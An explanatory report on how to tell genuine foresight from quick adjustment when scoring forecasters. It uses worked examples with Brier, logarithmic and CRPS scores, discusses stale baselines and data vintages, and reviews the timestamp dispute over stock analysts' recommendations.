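# Telling foresight from quick adjustment when scoring forecasters whose outcomes arrive late

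## What a forecaster's score does and does not show

To score forecasters, a weather service or a forecasting tournament collects numerical forecasts, waits for the outcomes, marks each forecast for how close it came, and averages the marks. People use the averages to decide whom to listen to next time. An average ranks forecasters tolerably well on the questions they have already answered, but it is a poorer guide to where their accuracy came from. That matters when the quantity being forecast mostly stays the same and occasionally jumps.

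In this made-up example, two forecasters, Ada and Ben, predict a central bank's interest rate for ten months. On the first of each month, each gives a probability that the rate will be above 3% at the end of the month. The rate stays below 3% for five months, rises above it in the sixth and stays there. Ada reads the bank's statements and raises her forecast from 30% to 70% before the rise. Ben always says 10% if the rate was below 3% last month and 90% if it was above. The table gives their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

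| Months | Above 3%? | Ada's forecast | Ben's forecast | Ada's score each month | Ben's score each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | No | 30% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 6 | Yes | 70% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 7–10 | Yes | 70% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Ada and Ben have the same average score, but Ada takes a small penalty for her doubts every month, while Ben takes nearly all of his in month six. A household deciding whether to fix its mortgage needs a warning before the rate moves. Ada might give one, but Ben never will, because his rule uses only last month's rate. Ben does better in the many months when nothing happens: through month five, his average penalty is 0.01 and hers is 0.09. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, the World Meteorological Organization's guide to grading weather forecasts, warns that pooling many forecasts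 can tilt the result in this way towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather.

The quiet months have to stay in the record, because trusting whoever predicted the last jump works badly. A third forecaster who said 90% every month would have beaten both Ada and Ben in month six, but would have averaged 0.41. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) finds more generally that when people judge forecasters only on extreme outcomes, and those outcomes are hard to predict, even the most skilful forecasters available look bad.

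### The scores

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters into "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. For a yes/no question, the usual modern form is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large. Comparing published figures therefore requires knowing which version each one uses. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale.

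It rained on three of the ten occasions in Brier's example. A forecaster who couldn't tell wet occasions from dry ones and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better. Saying 20% every time, as the long-run climate might suggest, would have scored 0.44. So a forecaster gets some credit just for knowing how often it rained over the period. Brier thought this was proper, and it was for his purpose, but Ben's score depends on the same kind of credit.

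The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36, and a 10% forecast of the same event scores 2.30. Some writers drop the minus sign, which makes higher scores better. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1 on the modern scale, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, prefers the logarithmic score because it is more sensitive to forecasts below 10% or above 90%, where many important questions lie.

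On the logarithmic score, Ben does slightly better than Ada, 0.33 to 0.36. If he had said 1% and 99% instead of 10% and 90%, he would have done worse than her on both scores (0.098 to 0.090 on Brier, 0.47 to 0.36 on the logarithmic score). Their ranking depends on how extreme Ben's probabilities are, although he doesn't foresee the jump in either case. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, make the general point that different scores in this family can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

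The usual score for a single-number forecast is mean squared error, the average of (forecast − outcome)². Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, notes how widely businesses use squared error, along with absolute and percentage errors. Suppose an index stands at 10 for four months and at 16 for the next five. A forecaster who repeats last month's value is exactly right in eight months and wrong by 6 in one, for a score of 36 ÷ 9 = 4. A forecaster who predicts the jump but misses by 2 every month also scores 4.

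When the forecast is a whole spread of probabilities over possible numbers, the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability the forecaster gives to an outcome of x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the actual outcome y was x or less and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the Brier score for "will the outcome be at most x?" over every possible x. If the forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

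A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score from any other report. Someone who believes 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 70%, and 0.25 from saying either 50% or 90%.

The Brier score, the logarithmic score and the CRPS are all strictly proper. That protects a scorer against dishonest forecasts, but Ben is honest and may well believe that next month will look like this one. Two other common measures do not settle the matter either. Counting how often each forecaster was on the right side of 50% puts Ada ahead, ten to nine, but it gives 51% and 99% the same credit, so forecasters have no reason to state their probabilities honestly. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, favours Ben. The event followed one of his six 10% forecasts and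 all four of his 90% forecasts, whereas it never followed Ada's 30% forecasts and always followed her 70% forecasts.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example of why calibration alone is not enough. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else is badly calibrated but far more useful.

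Differences in question difficulty also distort average scores. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that competing forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if they cover the same situations. Someone who always states an event's true base rate b expects a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of questions split evenly between coin tosses and these rare events. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who states only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, a better score, since lower is better. If the rare events are the jumps that somebody needs to hear about, choosing by average score selects the wrong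 forecaster.

### Dates and delays

Judging what a forecaster foresaw requires knowing when she made the forecast. Suppose that on 10 February she forecasts March's unemployment rate. That is the issue date, the date she made the forecast and could no longer change it. The outcome is the rate itself, complete on 31 March, so the horizon, the time from the issue date to the outcome, is 49 days. The statistics office publishes the rate on 20 April, and the tournament settles the question on 5 May. The outcome lag is the time from the outcome to its publication, which is 20 days here, or to its use in settling the question, which is 35 days.

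Three different things can be late, and each gives a forecaster different opportunities, though people tend to treat them all as waiting for the result.

- **The outcome may occur late.** A question about unemployment in 2040 leaves everybody equally without an answer, and no one can copy a number that does not yet exist. The burden falls mostly on the scorer, who has to wait.
- **Publication may come late.** On 10 April the March rate exists but the official figure does not. A forecaster with payroll data or job advertisements can work out roughly what has already happened. This is a real skill, and economists have a name for it, nowcasting, but it concerns the recent past.
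- **Settlement may come late.** On 25 April the figure is public and the question is still open. A "forecast" issued that day need only repeat it.

The cleanest procedure, which Paleka and colleagues call the gold standard, is to put questions to forecasters before anyone can know the answers, wait, and then score the forecasts. This can take months or years. Many platforms let people revise in the meantime, so a single score covers forecasts from very different dates. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the platform averages a forecaster's score over the lifetime of each question to encourage people to keep their forecasts current. That is a sensible reason, but the average can hide a lack of foresight. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, the answer is public from day 60, and the platform counts every day until settlement. A forecaster who says 50% until day 60 and 100% from then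 on averages a Brier score of 0.15. That looks a good deal better than the 0.25 a coin toss scores, even though her forecasts were no better than a coin toss while the answer was unknown.

Good Judgment (2022), a company that sells forecasting services and so has an interest in the result, reports average Brier scores of 0.367 for first forecasts and 0.220 for updates. When it compared first forecasts with updates made on the same days, 1,691 days in all, the averages were 0.362 and 0.278. The gap shrinks from 0.147 to 0.084, so a large part of the updates' apparent advantage probably came from forecasting later. The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because the people who return to update may simply be better forecasters, and an update can be better because it anticipates events or because it takes in recent news.

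### Anticipation and robustness

A forecast shows anticipation if it contains information about a coming outcome that the forecaster could not have got from the outcomes already known at the issue date. That information can come from an ordinary source, such as the public statements Ada read.

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six requirements for forecasting a break, meaning a sudden, lasting change, before it arrives: the break must be predictable; relevant information must exist; the forecaster must have it at the time; the forecasting model must use it; there must be a workable way of choosing that model; and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. Their example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. Nobody had information that could have predicted the earthquake, but once it had set the wave moving, instruments of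 a kind already working in the Pacific could have warned the coasts in its path. They admit that they have no clear-cut economic example of a break forecast in advance, which is a reason to look hard at any record that seems to contain one.

Robustness is scoring well without anticipation. A forecaster can achieve it by following recent outcomes quickly, as Ben does. He loses heavily once, when the level jumps, and then his rule corrects his forecasts. The extreme case is a copying forecaster, who repeats the latest outcome or market price, adjusted at most by a fixed rule. Paleka and colleagues observe that a language model able to look up a prediction market can match the human crowd by repeating the crowd's forecast.

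The other way is to spread probability widely. With the earlier index that moves between 10 and 16, a forecaster who hedges by giving each value a 50% chance every month has a CRPS of 1.5 whichever occurs. A follower who states last month's value as a certainty scores 0 in a quiet month and 6 in a month when the level switches. On average, the follower does better if switches are rare, and the hedger does better if they happen more often than one month in four. Neither knows in which month the level will switch. The hedger is doing nothing wrong, because a proper score encourages forecasters to admit when they do not know.

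(Statisticians also use "robust" of scoring rules themselves. King (2023), in *Choosing the right forecast*, uses it for a rule whose average a few freak observations cannot throw far off. That is a quality of the yardstick and has no bearing on how a forecaster came by her numbers.)

Robustness is worth having. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) describe the economist's methods for adapting after a change as a kind of insurance. The forecasts become more erratic in ordinary times, but they stop missing in the same direction month after month once the level has moved. Someone who can wait to react until after a change, such as a shopkeeper who restocks weekly, may need nothing more. But robustness is a different ability from foresight, and a long record of it is no evidence that a forecaster will see the next jump coming. Most forecasters have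 some of both, so the practical question is usually how much each contributes to a good score.

To tell foresight from quick adjustment, a scorer first dates each forecast and the information behind it. She then chooses a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could have made from what was available at the issue date, and measures how much better the forecaster scored. Finally, she looks separately at the periods around changes, checks whether the baseline has distorted the comparison, and counts the independent outcomes on which the verdict is based.

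## How earlier outcomes come to look like foresight

Ben forecast the interest rate from the previous month's rate alone, and he did well because the rate usually changed little from month to month. To find out how much of a score like his comes from repetition, a scorer compares it with the score of a baseline. The usual measure is the skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's mean squared error to the baseline's. A forecaster scores 0 if her error equals the baseline's, 0.5 if it is half the baseline's, and 1 if her forecasts are perfect. With the wrong baseline, a forecaster who only repeats the last outcome can get a high skill score.

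### Copying a persistent series

Imagine a monthly index that wanders around a long-run mean of zero. Each month it keeps nine-tenths of last month's value and receives a random shock that nobody can predict:

y(t) = 0.9·y(t−1) + shock

Here y(t) is this month's value and y(t−1) is last month's. Suppose the index has a variance of 1, meaning its squared distance from the mean averages 1 over a long period. The part carried over from last month accounts for 0.9² = 0.81 of that variance, and the shock accounts for the other 0.19.

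Ben multiplies last month's value by 0.9 and issues the result as his forecast. He misses only the shock, so his mean squared error is 0.19. A baseline that always gives the long-run mean has a mean squared error of 1, so Ben's skill score is 1 − 0.19 ÷ 1 = 0.81, which means he removed 81% of the baseline's error without anticipating anything. No one can expect to score higher on this index, because the remaining error comes from shocks that are unpredictable by construction.

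The 81% depends more on the index than on Ben. If the index kept half of last month's value instead of nine-tenths, the same copying would score 25%, and if it kept 99%, it would score 98%. A scorer who used the long-run mean as a baseline for everybody would therefore rate forecasters of slow-moving quantities above forecasters of fast-changing ones, even if all of them only copied.

Ben shrinks last month's value slightly because the index tends to drift back towards its mean. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, give the general recipe for a forecast h periods ahead:

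forecast = ρ(h) × latest value + (1 − ρ(h)) × long-run mean

The weight ρ(h) is the autocorrelation, a measure of how closely values h periods apart move together. For Ben's index it is 0.9 one month ahead and 0.28 twelve months ahead, so in a twelve-month forecast he would give the mean most of the weight. A persistence forecast, which repeats the latest value, does almost as well as Ben one month ahead, with an error of 0.20. Twelve months ahead its error is 1.44, which is worse than forecasting the mean. Weather forecasts follow the same pattern. According to *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024), persistence beats the long-run mean at short range, but at long range its root-mean-square error (the square root of mean squared error) levels off at √2 times the mean's.

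A forecast that combines persistence (the latest conditions) with climatology (the long-run mean) is more accurate than either alone, so a forecaster compared with it gets a lower skill score. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, was surprised that meteorologists had known this for about thirty years and had hardly changed how they graded forecasts. Some have since deliberately built models that copy earlier outcomes. Lloyd-Hughes et al. (2004) describe one called ENSO–CLIPER, a statistical model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It combines the latest conditions, their month-to-month trend and the long-run mean, and its developers meant it as a "no skill" control for more sophisticated models.

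A line chart over time makes it hard to spot a forecaster who just repeats the last outcome, because the forecasts trace the same line as the outcomes, shifted one step to the right. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that the match looks convincing because people notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, while the forecast error is the vertical gap, which can be large whenever the series moves sharply. A scatter plot of outcomes against forecasts is less misleading because it has no time axis.

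Forecasts like this are common among professionals. In *Trapped in the Here and Now*, Spiwoks, Gubaydullina and Hein (2011) examined close to 160,000 interest-rate predictions by financial analysts, in almost 1,200 series, and found that 98.5% of the series reflected current market trends rather than future ones. If a market rate moves like a random walk, where each change is unrelated to earlier changes and nothing pulls the rate back, the latest value is the best forecast available, so even a conscientious analyst's record will look like a copy of earlier rates.

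### A baseline one month behind

Comparing Ben with a baseline built from last month's value, rather than with the long-run mean, shows that he has no foresight if the scorer uses the same month's value as Ben. The best simple baseline given y(t−1) is 0.9·y(t−1), which is also Ben's forecast. Both have an error of 0.19, so his skill is zero.

But suppose the scorer's data arrive a month late. At the issue date, Ben has y(t−1), but the scorer builds the baseline from y(t−2). The best forecast from that older figure is 0.9² × y(t−2), or 0.81·y(t−2), because it allows for two months of drift towards the mean. Its mean squared error is 1 − 0.81² = 0.344. Ben's error is still 0.19, so his skill score is now 1 − 0.19 ÷ 0.344 = 0.45.

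Ben's forecasts are the same in both comparisons. The 45% measures the value of having last month's figure, which the scorer has mistaken for knowledge of this month's figure.

Suppose the index stands at 0 in January, 1 in February and 0.8 in March. Ben has seen February's figure when he forecasts 0.9 for March. The baseline uses only January's figure and forecasts 0. Ben misses by 0.1 and the baseline by 0.8, so to the scorer he appears to have foreseen a rise that he had already observed.

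The older the baseline, the better he looks:

| Latest outcome in the baseline | Baseline's mean squared error | Ben's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Same month as Ben's | 0.190 | 0% |
| One month older | 0.344 | 45% |
| Two months older | 0.469 | 59% |
| Five months older | 0.718 | 74% |
| Eleven months older | 0.920 | 79% |
| None (long-run mean) | 1.000 | 81% |

The first month of delay raises Ben's skill score more than halfway from zero to its maximum. The effect is strongest when outcomes are most persistent, which is also when scorers are most likely to consider a persistence baseline. For a series that keeps a share ρ of its previous value, a one-period delay gives a copier a skill score of ρ² ÷ (1 + ρ²). That is 20% when ρ is 0.5 and approaches 50% as ρ approaches 1. On a random walk, a copier using outcomes four periods newer than the baseline's appears to have 80% skill.

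Collecting more forecasts does not help. Over ten months Ben's skill score might come out at 20% or 60% by chance, but over a thousand months it will settle close to 45%, and a statistical test will show beyond reasonable doubt that he beats the baseline. That result would be correct, but the scorer could not learn from it that the baseline was a month old.

Baselines can be stale even when nobody is trying to flatter the forecaster. A scorer may download a series that the statistics office publishes late, or fix the baseline when a question opens and then let forecasters update for weeks. Averaging can also make a baseline stale. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025) finds "substantial spurious predictability" when exchange-rate forecasts built from daily data are compared with a no-change forecast that repeats the last period's average. Sometimes the forecaster is at fault.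 *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes a model that is supposed to forecast one day ahead but needs statistics covering the whole of the current day. It can't be run until midnight, so for staff who work from nine to five it is a same-day model.

Ben deserves some credit if February's official figure was still unpublished and he worked it out by nowcasting. But he would have received the same 45% skill score by reading the figure on a public website that the scorer had not checked. He knew nothing about March's shock in either case.

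### When the level moves

So far the index has varied around a fixed mean. Many economic series also undergo location shifts, which are lasting jumps in the level around which they vary. After such a shift, a forecaster who relies on the old level can be wrong month after month, and one who follows recent outcomes can seem to have foresight by comparison.

Suppose the index's long-run mean moves from 0 to 10. The index still keeps nine-tenths of last month's value, but it now drifts towards 10:

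y(t) = 0.9·y(t−1) + 1 + shock

The extra 1 is one-tenth of the new mean. Ben's rule, 0.9·y(t−1), leaves it out, so his forecasts are too low by 1 on average every month until he changes the rule. His mean squared error rises from 0.19 to 1.19. Ben follows recent outcomes closely, but the old mean is built into his multiplier. A forecaster who always gave the old mean would eventually miss by about 10 each month.

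Castle and colleagues, in their overview of forecasting when economies change abruptly, show that the same thing happens to a large family of economic models. An equilibrium-correction model predicts that a variable will move back towards a normal level. If the normal level shifts, the model's forecasts keep returning towards the old one. In their algebra, even a forecaster who had discovered the exact process generating the data would make errors in the same direction, period after period, if the variable's mean then moved. By contrast, if that mean stays put and the model's other coefficients change, her errors get larger but are not consistently too high or too low.

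Castle and Hendry (2019), in *Seeing into the Future*, plot successive forecasts of American GDP, each reaching eight quarters ahead. When the Great Recession began, the forecasts kept pointing up while actual GDP fell, so the chart looked like the spines of a hedgehog. The errors lasted until near the bottom of the recession.

A simple fix is for Ben to add the error his rule made last month to this month's forecast. In the first month after the shift he still misses by 1 on average, because last month's error came before the shift. From the second month the correction includes the missing 1, and his forecasts are right again on average. Economists call this a form of intercept correction. Castle and colleagues point out that it amounts to differencing the model, which means forecasting from recent changes and leaving out the old mean. Repeating last month's value would also work eventually,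 but while the index climbed to its new level, the forecasts would be too low by 1 in the first month, 0.9 in the second and 0.81 in the third.

The repair makes the forecasts noisier. Ben now adds last month's error to his forecast, including last month's shock, which doesn't help predict this month's outcome. His new error is this month's shock minus last month's, with a variance of 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. This doubles his mean squared error in quiet times but cuts it from 1.19 to 0.38 after the shift. The repair is worthwhile only if the miss he would otherwise repeat is larger than a typical shock, which here means a move in the mean of more than about 0.44. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015), in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, analysed when such devices work under a wider range of conditions. In a later overview, they similarly conclude that differencing helps when the shift is large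 relative to the model's ordinary disturbances.

Ben could also add the average of his rule's last four errors. That lowers his error in quiet times from 0.38 to about 0.24, but he needs four months instead of one to remove the bias. Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, develop smoothed methods of this general kind, which keep much of the speed of naive forecasts with less variance, especially at longer horizons. They report that such methods greatly reduced the persistent errors of macroeconomic models and professional forecasters on British productivity and ten-year American Treasury yields.

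In their overview, Castle and colleagues tested forecasting methods on British GDP. They fitted models to data from 1958 to 2007 and then forecast annual growth one quarter ahead, from the start of 2008 to the middle of 2011. This gave 14 forecasts for most methods and 13 for those using several variables. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Method | Average overestimate of growth | Root-mean-square error |
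|---|---|---|
| Model using past growth | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| Same model, plus its last error | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Model using growth, inflation and interest rates | 1.21 | 2.04 |
| Same model, differenced | 0.02 | 1.14 |
| Repeat the last growth figure | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| Smoothed device, averaging four quarters | 0.09 | 1.80 |

Adding last quarter's error to the first model cut its squared error by 65%. With the uncorrected model as the baseline, the corrected one would have had a skill score of 0.65 during the worst recession in decades, although the correction contained no information about the recession beyond the latest GDP figures.

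The table also shows that some ways of following are better than others. Repeating the last figure removed nearly all of the bias but hardly reduced the typical error, and averaging over four quarters was slower still. When Castle and colleagues forecast quarterly instead of annual growth, repeating the last figure did much better, with a root-mean-square error 29% below the first model's. A copier's reputation may therefore depend partly on how the outcome is defined.

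The corrected models would probably have done worse in real time. Castle and colleagues used the GDP figures as they stood in July 2011, while a forecaster at the time would have worked with provisional numbers. An odd figure at the end of a series may be the start of a shift or a mistake that the statistics office will later revise, and at first nobody can tell which. A forecaster should adjust to a shift but ignore a mistake. If she treats a mistake as a shift, she will copy it into her next forecast.

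Unemployment gave the opposite result. Castle and colleagues found no sign of a location shift in the British unemployment rate between 2009 and 2014, even though GDP had fallen by 6%. Their four models forecast it fairly well, and correcting them for their last error raised their mean squared errors by 49% to 104%. Six annual outcomes are weak evidence, but the increase is in line with the doubling in Ben's case. In two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, 1944–49 and 1975–80, the robust methods were again more accurate.

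The ranking of forecasters over a given period depends heavily on whether the level of the series they were forecasting shifted during that period. Castle and Hendry warn that when shifts are unpredictable, a model's forecasting record may be unrelated to how close the model is to the truth. The correction that improved the GDP forecasts contains no theory of recessions, so its success doesn't show that the forecaster who used it understands what causes them.

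Castle and Hendry also note that no known method protects a forecast against a shift that comes after the forecast is made. To do better in the first month, the forecaster needs information beyond past outcomes. In earlier work on forecasting breaks, Castle and colleagues separate the ordinary forces that move an economic variable from the "break drivers" that change its level, such as new laws, wars or inventions. Their example is the demand for money, which usually depends on prices, incomes and the cost of holding cash. That relationship broke when the Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on accounts from which customers could withdraw at any time. Past figures on money holdings gave no warning of this, but someone following the legislation might have anticipated it.

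### A jump from 0 to 10

Averages can hide even a very good warning. In a simpler example without shocks, a level stands at 0, jumps to 10 and stays there. Ben repeats last month's value. Ada has some evidence that a jump is coming and forecasts 6 for the month it happens. After that, she misses by 3 every month.

| Month, counting from the jump | Ben's squared error | Ada's squared error |
|---|---|---|
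| 1 | 100 | 16 |
| 2–10 | 0 each month | 9 each month |
| Average over ten months | 10.0 | 9.7 |

Ada's and Ben's average squared errors are almost equal. The only evidence that Ada anticipated anything comes from the first month, when her squared error was 84 lower than Ben's. Over the next nine months, her squared errors totaled 81 more than his.

Her narrow lead depends on when the scorer stops counting. If the record runs for one more month, Ben moves ahead, with an average of 9.1 to her 9.6. After a hundred months with no further jump, his average is 1.0 and hers is about 9.1. Nothing that happened in those extra months bears on who saw the jump coming. Her lead also depends on squaring the errors, which gives extra weight to Ben's one large miss. By average absolute error over the ten months, Ben wins easily, 1.0 to 3.1.

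Someone who used Ada's forecast in the first month and Ben's after that would have averaged 1.6, far better than either of them. Ada's warning was valuable, but her average score barely reflects it. But one month is too little to tell whether she was skilful or lucky.

If the scorer's baseline is also a month behind, Ben gets credit for predicting the jump. A baseline built from the outcome two months earlier is still 0 in both the first and second months, so its average squared error over the ten months is 20. Measured against it, Ben has a skill score of 50% and Ada 52%. Against an up-to-date baseline, which is the same as Ben's forecast, he scores 0% and she scores 3%. The second month is the most misleading because the stale baseline is 0 while Ben's forecast and the outcome are both 10. He appears to have predicted the jump exactly, although it had happened a month earlier.

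## Establishing what was known when each forecast was made

Ben earned a 45% skill score for copying because the scorer built the baseline from figures a month older than his. She could have caught the mistake by recording when each figure became available. Besides the issue date, she needs to know when each outcome occurred, when somebody could first have known it privately, when it was published, when any revisions were made, and when the tournament used it to settle the question.

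The table shows such a record for an invented question about how much the economy will grow in the second quarter (April to June). The first published figure settles the question.

| Date | Entry in the record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Earlier outcome published | The statistics office puts first-quarter growth at 0.6% |
| 20 May | Issue date | Ada forecasts second-quarter growth of 0.3% |
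| 28 May | Earlier outcome revised | The office lowers first-quarter growth to 0.2% |
| 30 June | Outcome occurs | The second quarter ends |
| 18 July | Outcome known privately | The office's staff finish a draft estimate |
| 30 July | Outcome published | The office puts second-quarter growth at 0.1% |
| 5 August | Question settled | The tournament scores the forecasts against 0.1% |
| 28 August | Outcome revised | The office raises second-quarter growth to 0.4% |

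The record includes the first-quarter figure because a persistence baseline uses it as the forecast for the second quarter. If Ada changes her forecast in June, the new forecast gets its own issue date and its own baseline, which has to use the revised figure of 0.2% available by then.

The private date is usually the hardest to fill in. Outsiders rarely learn when a statistics office finished its draft, and a payroll company may have a good idea of the figure weeks before then. A scorer who can't find the date can enter the earliest plausible one and mark it as a guess. The private date is mainly useful for identifying forecasts worth checking, such as a very accurate one issued on 25 July by somebody with access to the data.

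Ada's forecast was partly nowcasting, because more than half of the second quarter was over by 20 May. If she had waited until 10 July, it would have been entirely nowcasting. Economists routinely describe both kinds as forecasts of second-quarter growth, so a scorer needs the dates to distinguish them from forecasts made in March.

### Data vintages

A vintage is the version of a data series that was available on a particular date. In the latest vintage on 20 May, first-quarter growth was 0.6%. A scorer who downloads the same series in September finds 0.2% instead, often with no sign that the figure was revised.

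The choice of vintage can reverse whether Ada appears to beat a persistence forecast. Her forecast of 0.3% missed the settled figure of 0.1% by 0.2 points, for a squared error of 0.04. A persistence forecast from the 20 May vintage would have been 0.6%, with a squared error of 0.25, so her skill score on this question is 1 − 0.04 ÷ 0.25 = 0.84. A persistence forecast from the September vintage is 0.2%, with a squared error of 0.01. Against that baseline her skill score is −3, so she looks far worse than someone who repeated the last figure. But nobody could have repeated 0.2% on 20 May, because the office had not yet published it. If the office had instead revised first-quarter growth up to 1.0%, the September baseline would have overstated her skill, with a score of 0.95.

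Revisions affect the outcome too. Ada missed the first estimate of second-quarter growth by 0.2 points but the revised one by only 0.1. Either estimate is a reasonable choice for scoring, since markets react to the first and the revised one is probably nearer the truth. But the rules should state which estimate will be used before anyone issues a forecast, so that the scorer can't decide who wins by choosing between them later.

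Company accounts also have vintages. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, the American energy company, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many data repositories no longer give the original numbers. Someone who used these repositories to test a forecasting method on those years would be giving it figures that investors didn't have at the time. Saving a copy of the data on the day a forecast is issued is much easier than reconstructing it later.

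Even a series that is never revised can include figures that had not been published when a forecast was made. Guan and Chen (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting*, point out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the consumer price index for a month about ten days after the month ends. In a spreadsheet, March's index sits in the row marked March, so a test that simulates a decision on 31 March can easily use it. Lagging the series by a month corrects for the publication delay, but if the figures were later revised, the scorer also needs the version of the data available at the time.

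### The dispute over stock analysts

Brokerage analysts advise investors to buy, hold or sell particular shares. When an analyst raises or lowers a recommendation, the share price tends to move the same way over the surrounding days. Investors may be learning from the analyst, or both may be reacting to the same news. Daily prices can't distinguish these explanations if the news comes out in the morning and the recommendation in the afternoon. Researchers therefore turned to minute-by-minute prices, which made their conclusions depend on accurate timestamps.

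Altinkiliç and Hansen (2009), in *On the information role of stock recommendation revisions*, concluded that analysts often "piggyback" on recent news, typically downgrading a share after bad news and upgrading it after good news. In this report's terms, they found that analysts were mostly forecasters who copy. Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2014), in *Are Analysts’ Recommendations Informative?*, replied that the recorded times of the recommendations were later than the actual times.

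Altinkiliç and Hansen looked at analysts' upgrades and downgrades announced during trading hours and measured how far the price moved in the half-hour centred on the recorded time. According to Bradley and colleagues' 2012 working paper, the average return was 0.03% for upgrades and −0.03% for downgrades, and most of the price movement came before the recorded time. One would expect this pattern if the analysts were following the news, but also if they had actually spoken before then.

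Suppose an analyst upgrades a share at 8:30 a.m., and the price jumps as soon as the market opens at 9:30. If a database records the upgrade at 10:30, a researcher who measures the price from 10:15 to 10:45 will find no reaction. She will also see a jump an hour before the recorded time, and may reasonably conclude that the analyst was reacting to the jump.

To find out how often this happened, Bradley and colleagues studied recommendations for 537 companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 2002 to 2007. They used I/B/E/S, a commercial database of analysts' forecasts. For some of this period, I/B/E/S relied heavily on batches of files from brokers and recorded when the files arrived, not when the brokers announced their recommendations. Bradley and colleagues searched Dow Jones, Reuters and LexisNexis for all 3,993 recommendation changes that I/B/E/S had dated to trading hours, and found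 about 541 (13.55%). In 305 cases, the news story came before the time recorded in I/B/E/S, by 2.4 hours on average. Most of these recommendations had come out before the market opened.

Average returns in the half-hour around these re-dated recommendations were very different on the two clocks:

| Time used | Upgrades | Downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Database | −0.07% | −0.09% |
| Newswire | +1.83% | −2.10% |

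Both rows cover the same analysts and recommendations. The recommendations appear to have been uninformative to investors with the database's times, but to have moved prices by about 2% with the newswires' times.

However, the correction covers only a small part of the record. Bradley and colleagues could not find 86% of the daytime recommendations on the newswires, and those they found may be unusual, since journalists probably prefer to report recommendations that move prices. The newswire averages come from only 112 upgrades and 124 downgrades (Bradley, Clarke and colleagues, 2016, *The Information Content of Analysts’ Recommendations Revisited*).

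For the missing cases, they tried an indirect test. If these recommendations had also come out before the market opened, the share price should have moved overnight. It had, by an average of 0.82% for upgrades and −0.84% for downgrades, compared with almost nothing on days without a recommendation. But the price would also have moved overnight if analysts were piggybacking, reacting in the morning to news the company had released the evening before. The results were similar when Bradley and colleagues left out days with earnings announcements or management guidance, which removes the most obvious sources of such news but not all of them. Late time stamps clearly explain the missing price reaction for the 305 re-dated recommendations, and probably a good deal of it for the rest.

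Other evidence also favours the analysts. Hoechle, Schaub and Schmid, in *Time Stamp Errors and the Stock Price Reaction to Analyst Recommendation*, compared I/B/E/S with other sources and found that its dates for both recommendations and forecasts were systematically late. *Do Analyst Stock Recommendations Piggyback on Recent Corporate News?* (2015) matched recommendations from 2003 to 2010 with a large database of company news and found that only 27.9% of recommendation changes went in the same direction as the preceding news. Analysts had issued 70% of the changes outside trading hours, which earlier minute-by-minute studies had not covered, and prices reacted more strongly to these than to changes issued during trading hours.

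Most recommendations, however, do not coincide with a sudden price jump. Bradley and colleagues found a jump in the same 15 minutes as 25% of recommendations, after leaving out jumps that coincided with other announcements, compared with 0.44% of all 15-minute intervals. A price reaction also shows only that investors treated a recommendation as news. To find out whether the analyst was right about the company, a scorer would have to compare the recommendation with what later happened to the company.

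The lateness was probably uneven across analysts as well. Bradley and colleagues (2016) estimated that late time stamps were less common for star analysts and those at prestigious banks, and more common for independent analysts. This evidence is suggestive because they used a daytime time stamp as a proxy for a late one. If the estimate is right, ranking analysts by the price reaction at the recorded time would have placed independent analysts lower partly because the database more often gave them late time stamps.

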